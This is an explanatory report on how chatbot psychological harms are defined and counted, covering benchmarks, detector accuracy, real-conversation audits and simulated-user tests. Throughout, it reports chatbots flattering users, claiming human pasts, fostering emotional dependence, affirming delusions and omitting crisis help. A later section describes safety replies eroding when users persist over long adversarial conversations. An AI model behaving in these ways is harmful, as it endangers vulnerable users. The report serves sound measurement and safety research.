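In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) defined unacceptable replies so that they would not need to judge a user's state of mind. They first wrote a design code for chatbots' social behaviour. They held two listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists, consulted safety staff at several leading AI companies, and worked with lawyers involved in suits over young users' deaths and sexual relationships with chatbots. They also drew on research into human relationships, which links flattery, agreement and self-disclosure to liking and attachment.

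The code's three principles are that a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect its users' relationships with people, and avoid prolonging conversations beyond what users need. Huang and colleagues turned these into ten rules that an assessor can check in a single reply. For example, a chatbot must not invent a childhood or present itself as a replacement for human company, and it must disclose that it is an AI when a user treats it as a person. They later dropped the rule on suggesting new channels of communication because they found no violations of it in their data.

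To test the remaining nine, they started from 3.2 million real ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. A series of increasingly capable models searched the casual English conversations for replies that broke a rule, which produced 322 opening messages. The team had models rewrite other real messages to make violations more likely, which added 647. They paired each message with the rules that at least one older model had broken when answering it, giving 3,147 checks. The models under test then answered every message once, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies.

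The team released the opening messages and results for 22 models in May 2026, and later added four models released in September:

| Model | Checks violated on opening messages | Checks violated in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |

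Grok improved the most. Grok 3 had the worst result of all, with violations in 67.3 percent of checks, and 19 months later Grok 4.7 had the best. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference. Across all 26 models, the chatbots most often broke the rules on disclosing that they are AI and on not replacing human relationships, each in 63 percent of checks. Even Grok 4.7 failed 53.1 percent of the disclosure checks.

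Companies could have trained their September models on the published messages, so the results for the 229 longer conversations, which Huang and colleagues kept private, are important. Grok 4.7 and Astra still came first and second in those conversations. Failure rates were higher there partly because a model failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule.

These percentages do not measure prevalence, because the checks cover situations in which older models had already failed. Grok's 13.8 percent, for example, does not mean that it misbehaves in 13.8 percent of conversations. Huang and colleagues describe the behaviours as "precursors of harm" and do not claim that a single bad reply injures anyone. Whether such replies cause injury is a separate question.

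The study's results on precision are mixed. Two human raters checked 180 replies and agreed with each other 87 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 82 percent of the time. For invented personal details, the model and the raters agreed in almost every case. On flattery, the raters agreed with each other 90 percent of the time, but none of the three models the team tried as judges agreed with them more than 70 percent of the time. These figures are rough because there were only 20 replies per rule. They still suggest that people can recognise excessive praise more consistently than software can, which matters for New York's ban on flattering minors. An operator that relied on an automated judge would miss some violations and flag many harmless replies.

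The choice of judge also affects whether a model would pass. All three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, but they differed in strictness. On the checks that all three could score, Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate was 28.5 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 29.3 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 41.2 percent with GPT-5.4. Under a legal limit of 30 percent, it would pass with the first two judges and fail with GPT-5.4. A regulator could use such a test now to compare products. To set a limit, it would have to specify the judge and the exact instructions, and plan for when the judge's maker withdraws it.

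### Turning a worry into a countable question

A definition of harm still doesn't say which users or conversations to count, or over what period. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a template for this:

Among S that O, how many R per T?

S is the subject (the people or conversations at risk), O is the opportunity for harm, R is the event to count, and T is the period. For Tansy, the question might be how many conversations each month contain no crisis referral even though a user expresses suicidal thoughts after the fortieth message. The operator estimated 450 before its mitigations and 90 afterwards. Changing any part of the question would change the answer, so two companies can compare their figures only if they ask the same question.

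Mengesha and colleagues applied the template to suicide and self-harm. Their subject was conversations between Americans and chatbots, and the opportunity was a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or behaviour, or failed to discourage them. The event they count is the chatbot's behaviour, whether or not the user was harmed.

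The team first tried public incident databases, which collect mostly news reports. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful events in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries described broad patterns rather than individual cases. The OECD's database had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one and three remained after the team removed duplicates and general stories. Incident records could therefore show that such harm had occurred and give a minimum count, but they could not show how common it was or whether chatbots were becoming safer.

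For that, the team combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of chatbot use:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The share fell by almost half while the total rose by two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "Mitigating", meaning that each conversation is becoming safer while more people are exposed. Their simulation gave that label a weight of only 59 percent, with most of the rest going to "Unclassifiable". Legislators have to choose which measure a standard uses, because the share would show progress and the total would show a growing problem.

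The totals are probably too high. OpenAI's figures for bad responses came from deliberately challenging conversations, and the team applied them to all conversations about suicide and self-harm. The team also assumed that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, which is doubtful for companion products. The trend is more reliable than the totals if these errors stayed similar in both years.

### Slow harms, mixed effects and adults who choose a companion

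Incident databases rarely record slow harms like those from Tansy's March fault, which discouraged lonely users from seeing friends. The template can still produce a precise question about them: among teenagers who saw friends every week when they joined Tansy, how many see them less than once a month three months later? The operator would have to survey the same users twice, and would need a comparison group to know how many would have seen their friends less often without Tansy.

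The law's definition fits gradual harms badly, because a teenager who sees friends slightly less each month may never suffer "severe" harm. Adam's Law covers this gap indirectly by restricting chatbot behaviour, such as encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. This restriction is sensible if the behaviour does contribute to isolation. An operator with a working detector could also monitor dependence directly.

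Some harms come with benefits. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1119 notes that companion chatbots can ease loneliness and help people practise social skills. In vetoing AB 1064, Governor Newsom wrote that its restrictions might unintentionally keep minors from using such products at all. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis should subtract any harm that chatbots prevent. But subtraction can hide the people who are harmed. If, among 1,000 lonely users of Tansy, 200 become less lonely and 20 withdraw from their families, the group is better off on average even though 20 people are worse off. A standard could require the operator to report both numbers and to reduce the harm to the 20 where it can do so without taking the benefit from the 200. The definition of "covered harm" makes no allowance for benefits, though an operator might argue that a mitigation that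 destroys them is not reasonable.

A definition based on distress could also penalise a helpful reply. If a user believes that his neighbours are spying on him, a chatbot may upset him by questioning the belief or please him by agreeing. A behavioural definition is better here because it can count affirming the delusion as a fault regardless of how the user feels at the time.

Adults raise a different problem, since many of them know what a companion chatbot is and want one. Huang and colleagues' design code treats its rules as defaults that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for romantic role-play. The same declaration of love would then break the rules in one conversation but not in another, so an assessor has to know what the user requested. Adam's Law mostly avoids the issue by defining covered harm only for children. The Chamber's coalition had objected to an earlier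 draft whose references to "users" could have extended some duties to adults.

Knowingly choosing a companion does not rule out harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes an article in *MIT Technology Review* that asks whether people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with an AI when the alternative for many is nothing at all. If having no alternative always invalidated consent, a regulator could overrule any lonely adult. A narrower test is whether users still endorse the choice. An adult who enjoys a nightly romance with Tansy and sees friends as before has not obviously suffered harm. One who has repeatedly tried to stop and can't, or who has come to believe that Tansy is a real person, has a problem that the original consent did not cover. The design code makes a similar exception for role-play, in which the chatbot should break character when the user shows signs of dependence.

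## Can harm be counted in real conversations?

After deciding what to count, an operator has to find it in users' conversations. Tansy's operator is looking for suicidal thoughts, which are rare, and it can't pay people to read the conversations of 2 million users.

### From flags to an estimate

The operator usually starts with a random sample of users or conversations from a stated period and runs a detector over it to flag possible cases. The detector is now often a language model with written instructions. Clinicians then read a subset of the sample, including some conversations that the detector did not flag, and decide which cases are real. Their labels give the detector's sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of non-cases it does not flag.

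The operator needs both figures because the flags are a mixture of true cases and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives the correction:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take Tansy's sample of 100,000 users again, 150 of whom (0.15 percent) expressed suicidal thoughts, and suppose the operator looks for them with a detector whose sensitivity is 90 percent:

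| | Specificity 99.5% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 135 | 135 |
| False alarms | 499 | 100 |
| All flags | 634 (0.63%) | 235 (0.23%) |
| Share of flags that are real | 21% | 57% |

Only about one in five of the first detector's flags is real, and its raw count is about four times the true count. The formula corrects the raw rate of 0.63 percent to 0.15 percent.

But the correction works only if the operator knows the specificity almost exactly. If the clinicians' labels put it at 99.6 percent instead of 99.5, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.26 percent. At 99.4 percent it gives 0.04 percent, and at 99.3 percent it gives a negative number. Sensitivity matters much less. An operator that believed it was 80 percent instead of 90 would get 0.17 percent. To measure the specificity to within a tenth of a point, clinicians would have to read the conversations of roughly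 19,000 users who do not have the problem. Human readers are scarce, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up.

An easier method is to read only the 634 flags, which would confirm the 135 true cases among them. It would not find the 15 cases that the detector missed among more than 99,000 unflagged users. Clinicians who reviewed 1,000 of those users at random would probably find none, and finding none would only rule out a miss rate above about 0.3 percent, which is twice the prevalence the operator is trying to measure. The number of confirmed flags is therefore a minimum for the number of true cases.

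### How accurate the detectors are

Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, published both figures for ASTRA, a detector that gives a version of GPT-5 written instructions and a whole conversation to read. Three clinicians wrote 100 invented conversations between a user and an AI therapist. About half of the risky behaviour in them was meant to be overt, such as a plan for suicide, and half subtle, such as calling life pointless. ASTRA looked for eight problems, four on each side of the conversation, and its accuracy was above 90 percent for all of them. Accuracy is a flattering measure when most conversations lack the problem, so the separate figures are more useful:

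| Problem | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| User has thoughts of self-harm | 100% (84–100) | 100% (95–100) |
| AI therapist responds badly to those thoughts | 74% (54–90) | 100% (95–100) |
| AI therapist is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 68% (46–85) | 99% (93–100) |

ASTRA made no mistakes about users' self-harm, but 100 conversations are too few to distinguish a specificity of 95 percent from one of 99.9 percent. That difference is decisive for Tansy, because at 95 percent only about one flag in 34 would be real. ASTRA was also worse at spotting the AI's faults, which a harm assessment most needs to find, than at spotting the user's distress. Szoke and colleagues do not consider ASTRA ready for real use. They used invented conversations because risky behaviour is rare, so a test on real ones would have required people to share and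 read many confidential chats.

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that psychological harm depends too much on the individual user, and builds up too slowly, for software to detect it in a conversation. They instead looked only at what the chatbot writes, and chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for its own sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

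The team generated 47,062 replies, most of them from prompts designed to provoke these behaviours. In its best system, a lightweight classifier screens every reply and a language model checks those that look suspicious. On replies that a single person had labelled, 86 percent of the system's flags were correct and it caught 76 percent of true cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer cases than the test set, which would normally lower the percentage of flags that are correct.

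In tests on real conversations, about 97 percent of flags were correct in a small public set of chats from people with delusional ideas, but only 76 percent were correct in excerpts from the companion app Replika. Role-play seems to be one difficulty. When the language model worked alone, it flagged 27 percent of Replika's replies for claiming to have a body, and most of those contained stage directions of the kind people write in shared fiction. The published rates for a broad sample of older ChatGPT-style conversations are hard to reconcile. The two-stage system flagged 1.5 percent of replies and the language model alone flagged 0.4 percent, although the two-stage system should flag only what the language model also flags. Akpinar and colleagues checked only flagged replies in the real data, so they do not know how many cases the system missed there, and they do not estimate prevalence.

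Flagged replies clustered in 705 conversations from the study of delusional users. A reply that followed a flagged one was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show the same behaviour, depending on the behaviour. Ten flagged replies may therefore come from ten users or from one, and the second case is probably more worrying.

### Counting people in distress

OpenAI published the best-known counts on 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of trouble, with results for the new version of GPT-5 and the August version it replaced:

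| Possible sign of trouble | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use | Score on hard test conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77% → 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 50% → 97% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the first two user shares as 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The groups overlap because one person can show several signs.

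OpenAI called these initial estimates and warned that small differences in method could change them considerably. It also acknowledged that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will produce false alarms, as a test for a rare disease does. But the report doesn't give the detectors' sensitivity or specificity, or state whether the shares are corrected for detector errors. If 0.15 percent were the raw flagged share from a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity, the true share would be about 0.06 percent.

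Later updates do not settle the question. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users but did not say whether the 0.15 percent share had held. If it had, that would be about 1.35 million people. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, has no new shares either. It does show a weakness in counting by message, because some requests look harmless unless they are read alongside an earlier sign of distress, possibly in a separate chat. The company now has a model write short, temporary notes about such signs. In tests that spread the risk over several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian,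 2026).

Anthropic's count comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. About one in 300 of these conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. That is roughly twice OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning, but severe vulnerability also includes abuse, bereavement and financial collapse.

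### Counting what the chatbot did

Counts of people in distress are weak evidence of whether the chatbot treated them well. OpenAI's report measures this more directly, with reductions of 65 to 80 percent in unsatisfactory replies, but it doesn't give the rates before and after. A 65 percent reduction could mean that unsatisfactory replies fell from 10 percent of sensitive conversations to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent.

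The hard tests also showed larger improvements than real use in two of the three areas. Failures fell by 89 percent on the tests and 65 percent in real use for psychosis and mania, and by 94 and 80 percent for emotional reliance. For suicide and self-harm, the reductions were close, at 61 and 65 percent. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired ones, but they used a different baseline, comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. The improvement is probably real, since it appears in every measure, but its size is much less certain, partly because the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

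Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment, a broader category than bad crisis replies. A conversation is disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or having acted against their own values. A small model first discarded conversations where this was not an issue, such as routine programming. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

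Fewer conversations contained signs that the user had been affected. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and often to have acted on it. In another 0.018 percent, they had acted in ways that did not fit their values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the company deserves credit for the publication of such figures about its own product.

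The figures are less precise than they look. The 95 percent interval for adopted false beliefs is narrow, from 0.045 to 0.052 percent, because the sample was very large, but it accounts only for sampling error. If Opus wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 5,000, false alarms would make up about 40 percent of the flagged cases. The published check on Opus does not rule out that error rate. It found that over 95 percent of ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, but this measure counts rating a "moderate" conversation as "severe" as a success. The screening model also missed about a tenth of relevant conversations.

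User satisfaction cannot replace such a count. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief also got more approval than average. Ratings were lower only in conversations with regretted actions or judgements. Disempowerment also became more common in this set over the year to late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a change in Claude, in its users, or in the kind of user who leaves a rating.

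### A count of missed crises

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, came closest to the full procedure. They looked for failures in 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for its maker, Slingshot AI. Ash is trained to offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can display a helpline banner. The team counted a failure when a user was at risk of suicide or self-harm and neither the chatbot nor the classifier provided any resources.

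A language model judged each conversation four times. Psychologists then read those that the judge had flagged and Ash's own classifier had not:

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Votes needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
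| No real risk | 231 | 33 |
| Real risk, chatbot gave resources | 42 | 35 |
| Real risk, no resources | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm, not suicide. They amount to 0.015 percent of all conversations, or 0.38 percent of the 800 that the judge flagged. Stamatis and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound because nobody read the conversations that the judge did not flag. The 800 also include 264 in which psychologists found no risk. Excluding those raises the failure rate to 0.56 percent, and the rate would be higher still if some of the 456 that nobody reviewed were also false alarms.

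The drop from three failures to none is also not evidence that Ash improved. Requiring three votes reduced false alarms from 84 to 49 percent of the conversations the psychologists read, but it may also have hidden failures that received only one or two votes. Two of the three September cases were borderline. In one, the only sign was that the user typed "SH" in the last message.

The study also compared real use with four published sets of test questions. When testers asked for dangerous information about suicide and self-harm, Ash gave a harmful answer 0.4 percent of the time, and 10 percent when they added that it was for a presentation. GPT-5.2 gave one 29 percent of the time without that explanation and 23 percent with it. On a different set of 30 questions about suicide, Ash answered directly in 11 percent of runs and the GPT models in 54 to 68 percent. Stamatis and colleagues conclude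 that failure rates were far higher in the tests than in real use.

The numbers support that only loosely, because the tests and the real-world count measured different things. The tests measured harmful information, with Ash's classifier switched off. The real-world count measured missing crisis resources, so a conversation in which Ash gave dangerous advice beneath a helpline banner would have passed. Direct answers to some of the 30 test questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, were also acceptable. The size of any gap between failure rates in tests and in real use is therefore unknown.

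### Why the figures can't be compared

It would be useful to know whether ChatGPT, Claude or Ash is safest, but the published counts can't answer that:

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Active users | One week, 2025 | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort reality | Conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | 0.076% |
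| Stamatis and colleagues | Self-harm risk without crisis resources | Conversations | September and December 2025 | 0.015% |

A reported rate can vary greatly depending on whether it is measured per user, per conversation or per message. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten conversations a week and send 20 messages in each. If one user mentions suicide in three messages of a single conversation, that is 0.1 percent of users, 0.01 percent of conversations and 0.0015 percent of messages. An operator could make the problem look smaller by reporting only the share of messages.

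The period has a similar effect on shares of users. Tansy's 0.15 percent is monthly, while ChatGPT's is weekly. Over four weeks, a weekly 0.15 percent stays the same if the same people mention suicide every week, but rises to about 0.6 percent if different people do, assuming the product's user base doesn't change.

Definitions can differ even within a single report. OpenAI reports the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but its share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't show how many such messages a typical person in crisis sends. OpenAI also expects to keep refining its definitions and tools, and warns that future figures may not be comparable with past ones.

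An overall rate also depends on what people use the chatbot for. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of Claude's use. If a million more programmers started using Claude, its overall rate would fall even if lonely users were no better off. Separate rates for each kind of use would be fairer, especially when comparing a general assistant with a companion chatbot like Tansy.

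### What the logs leave out

Chat logs don't record what happens after a user closes the app. Someone who acts on bad advice and regrets it may never come back to say so, and when a user stops writing, the operator can't tell whether they have recovered, switched to a rival chatbot or died. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their counts of people actually affected as lower bounds. They found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that was not their own, but point out that people can take years to recognise this even in relationships with other humans.

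They also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person from one chat to the next or detect harms that develop slowly, which incident databases also tend to miss. An operator that keeps conversations for several months could link those from the same user, but it would still see only what the user chose to type about their life.

Counting failures in logs can also overstate harm. In one of Ash's three failures, the user talked about wanting to cut herself, and Ash calmed her down without mentioning a helpline. She later commented that the urge had gone away. The safeguard failed, but it isn't clear that she was harmed. She may have been lucky, and one comment is weak evidence, but a count of missing helplines would not distinguish her case from one where the user went on to injure herself.

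Some users also hide what they mean. Another Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. When they later used the symbols alone, the classifier missed the meaning, but the conversational model, which had the earlier explanation, interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. A count based on isolated messages would have missed this case.

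### Who may read the conversations

Outsiders could check these counts if they could read the conversations, but few records are more private. The studies protected privacy in different ways, each of which limited what the study could show. Stamatis and colleagues, with approval from a university ethics board, used only data from people who had agreed to share it, and those people may differs from people who did not agree. Sharma and colleagues had software group similar conversations and write summaries, so readers can see patterns but cannot check whether Opus judged any particular conversation correctly.

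Akpinar and colleagues suggest avoiding routine human review of live conversations and testing detectors on invented or already public ones. They would also encrypt the results, keep them only as long as necessary and forbid using them to judge individual users. These protections are sensible, but avoiding human review conflicts with accurate counting. An operator cannot learn a detector's specificity on its own traffic unless someone reads some of that traffic, and the Replika results suggest that figures from one kind of conversation may not apply to another. A reasonable compromise would be to ask a few thousand users for permission and pay clinicians to read their chats under strict confidentiality, though people in the worst distress may be the least likely to agree.

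Other improvements don't require giving outsiders access to conversations. Sharma and colleagues published the full instructions they gave their models, so another company could run the same count on its own chatbot. Operators could also publish the flagged share, the detector's sensitivity and specificity with their margins of error, and the number of conversations that clinicians read. Anyone could use these figures to redo the correction, and none of them identifies a user. California will start collecting referral counts in July 2027 but will not require these figures.

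## Do tests with simulated users show what happens in use?

Tests with simulated users don't expose anyone's private conversations, and an operator can run them before release, when there are no real conversations to read. The drawback is that a language model plays the user, and usually another one grades the chatbot.

### How such a test works

VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test that CHAI describes, is a good example because its makers have published both the code and a validation study. Spring Health, an American company that provides mental-health care through employers and health plans, co-led the test's development. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the May 2026 version.

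Tests with simulated users start with written user profiles. VERA-MH has 100, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. Each profile also has randomly assigned traits, such as age, isolation and openness about suicidal thoughts. A language model then plays each user in two conversations of up to 30 turns. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and described their feelings between asterisks. They now write short messages and end the conversation when the chatbot stops being useful.

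A second model grades each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot asked about the risk and guided the user to human care. It answers up to 35 narrow questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious faults. The first fault it finds on a point decides the rating for that point, so developers can see what went wrong. The failure rate is the share of relevant conversations with "high potential for harm". Evaluating one chatbot costs about $220.

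The grading model reads only the chatbot's text. Tansy would earn no credit for the helpline number that its separate detector displays.

### How well the graders agree

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested the grading on 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.70.

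| Who was compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o with the clinicians' majority | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 with the clinicians' majority | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the clinicians' majority | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the clinicians' majority | 0.77 |
| The four grading models with one another | 0.78 |
| One model grading the same conversations five times | 0.92–0.98 |

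Changing the grading model made little difference to overall agreement. But when two clinicians disagreed, their ratings were most often "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because a different answer to a single question can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

The grading models also missed some of the worst failures. By majority, the clinicians gave 106 ratings of high potential for harm. GPT-5.2 missed 16 of them (15 percent) and Sonnet 4.5 missed 24 (23 percent). Sonnet had the highest overall agreement of the four models but caught the fewest serious failures. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, but an operator should choose a grading model by how many serious failures it catches, not by overall agreement.

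The clinicians found that the chatbots almost never overlooked the risk altogether, but that in 53 percent of ratings the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and trained together for the task, which may have raised their agreement. All the researchers also worked for the company and owned shares in it. They tested an earlier version of VERA-MH with only ten user profiles, none representing a user under 18, and they recommend repeating the study with outside clinicians.

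### How realistic the simulated users were

The clinicians rated the simulated users' realism from 1 to 5, giving them an average of 3.4 for how they came across as people with mental-health problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. Their main complaint was that the simulated users repeated themselves. The developers have since tried to fix this by helping the simulated users remember what they have already said.

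A bigger problem is that the simulated users often did not follow their profiles. The clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72 percent of the time, and in most of the mismatches, the user seemed less at risk than intended. Their ratings of how openly the user talked about suicidal thoughts matched the profile only 37 percent of the time.

Openness matters because chatbots often do worse with guarded users. The company mpathic tested six models on 300 role-plays designed by clinicians, and Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than more ambiguous cases. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports that a model trained on simulated patients failed to escalate 33 of 256 difficult cases, most notably when patients hid a crisis behind harmless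 physical complaints. VERA-MH has trouble simulating guarded users, the group with whom chatbots most need testing.

It is also unclear how a simulated user should behave. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but that people tend to be more direct with chatbots. An unrealistic simulated user can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) examined failed attempts at practical tasks and found that the simulated user, not the AI agent under test, caused some of the failures.

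### Scenarios built from real cases

Researchers who invent user profiles may overlook ways people actually come to harm. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues started instead from 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot did and what happened to the user in each case. It then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, which gave 2,160 scenarios. In one real case, a man believed that a company had killed his chatbot companion. In one of the variations on that case, a 16-year-old girl with the same belief shoves her father when he tries to take her phone.

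GPT-5 also wrote all the users' messages, which follow clinical descriptions of how each condition worsens. The team sent them to four models, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It rated 37 percent of replies as making harm more likely. Among replies that were not neutral, the share was 55 percent for homicide and addiction, 50 percent for psychosis, 34 percent for suicide and 23 percent for depression. GPT-5-mini rated 90 percent of GPT-5's replies about anorexia as making harm less likely.

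Three of the four models did better once the crisis was more obvious:

| Model | Replies that made things worse, first stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 10.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.2% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.9% | 35.2% |
| Euryale, a model popular for role-play | 54.9% | 60.9% |

Every scenario came from a case that had ended badly, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. GPT-5-mini graded the replies using a description of the scenario, including the expected outcome, but without the earlier conversation. Its grades may have been harsher because the description included a death, and it could not detect a chatbot repeating the same mistake. GPT-5's lead may be partly due to bias, because GPT-5 wrote the messages and the grader was a smaller model from the same family.

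The most important limitation is that the simulated users' messages were fixed in advance. Their crises worsened however good the replies were, so the study measured how chatbots respond to a worsening crisis but not whether they cause one.

### What happens over a hundred messages

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) examined what happens when a user keeps pursuing a harmful request after being refused. The simulated user, who was not in distress, sought either specialist medical advice or information about building weapons. The same model played both the user and the assistant, and a safety classifier called Llama Guard labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

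For short conversations, the researchers generated two possible messages at every step and followed every branch up to the assistant's sixth reply. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. For long conversations, they ran 2,500 separate conversations per model and request, each continuing to the 51st reply.

| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
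| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline happened in the first six replies, but it continued long after the point where many tests stop. The replies grew less safe even as the user's messages became less openly harmful, which suggests that the earlier conversation affected them. But a user can still pursue the original aim with a harmless-looking follow-up, so Salmani and Lewis do not claim to have found the cause.

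They tested two requests on three fairly small models without a consumer product's safeguards, and no one checked Llama Guard's results by hand. Their figures therefore can't predict how often a distressed user would get a bad reply from ChatGPT. The decline isn't inevitable, since OpenAI's October 2025 version of GPT-5 stayed fairly steady over 40 turns. Morrin notes that Anthropic's December 2025 results, from conversations that apparently ran to 15 turns, gave only overall rates, which can hide such a decline.

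### Newer results from consumer products

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI tested several products through their public interfaces between May and July 2026. A model played six users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns. The simulated user had suicidal thoughts in every conversation and a plan in half of them. GPT-5.4 checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as glorifying suicide or taking the place of professional care.

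| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours flagged |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, three characters | 85.0–92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok fully recognised the risk in 85 percent of conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them, so a test that scored only recognition would have missed the harmful behaviour. When the user had an explicit plan, GPT-5.5's rate of harmful behaviour fell from 23.3 to 10.0 percent, while Grok's rose from 65 to 100 percent.

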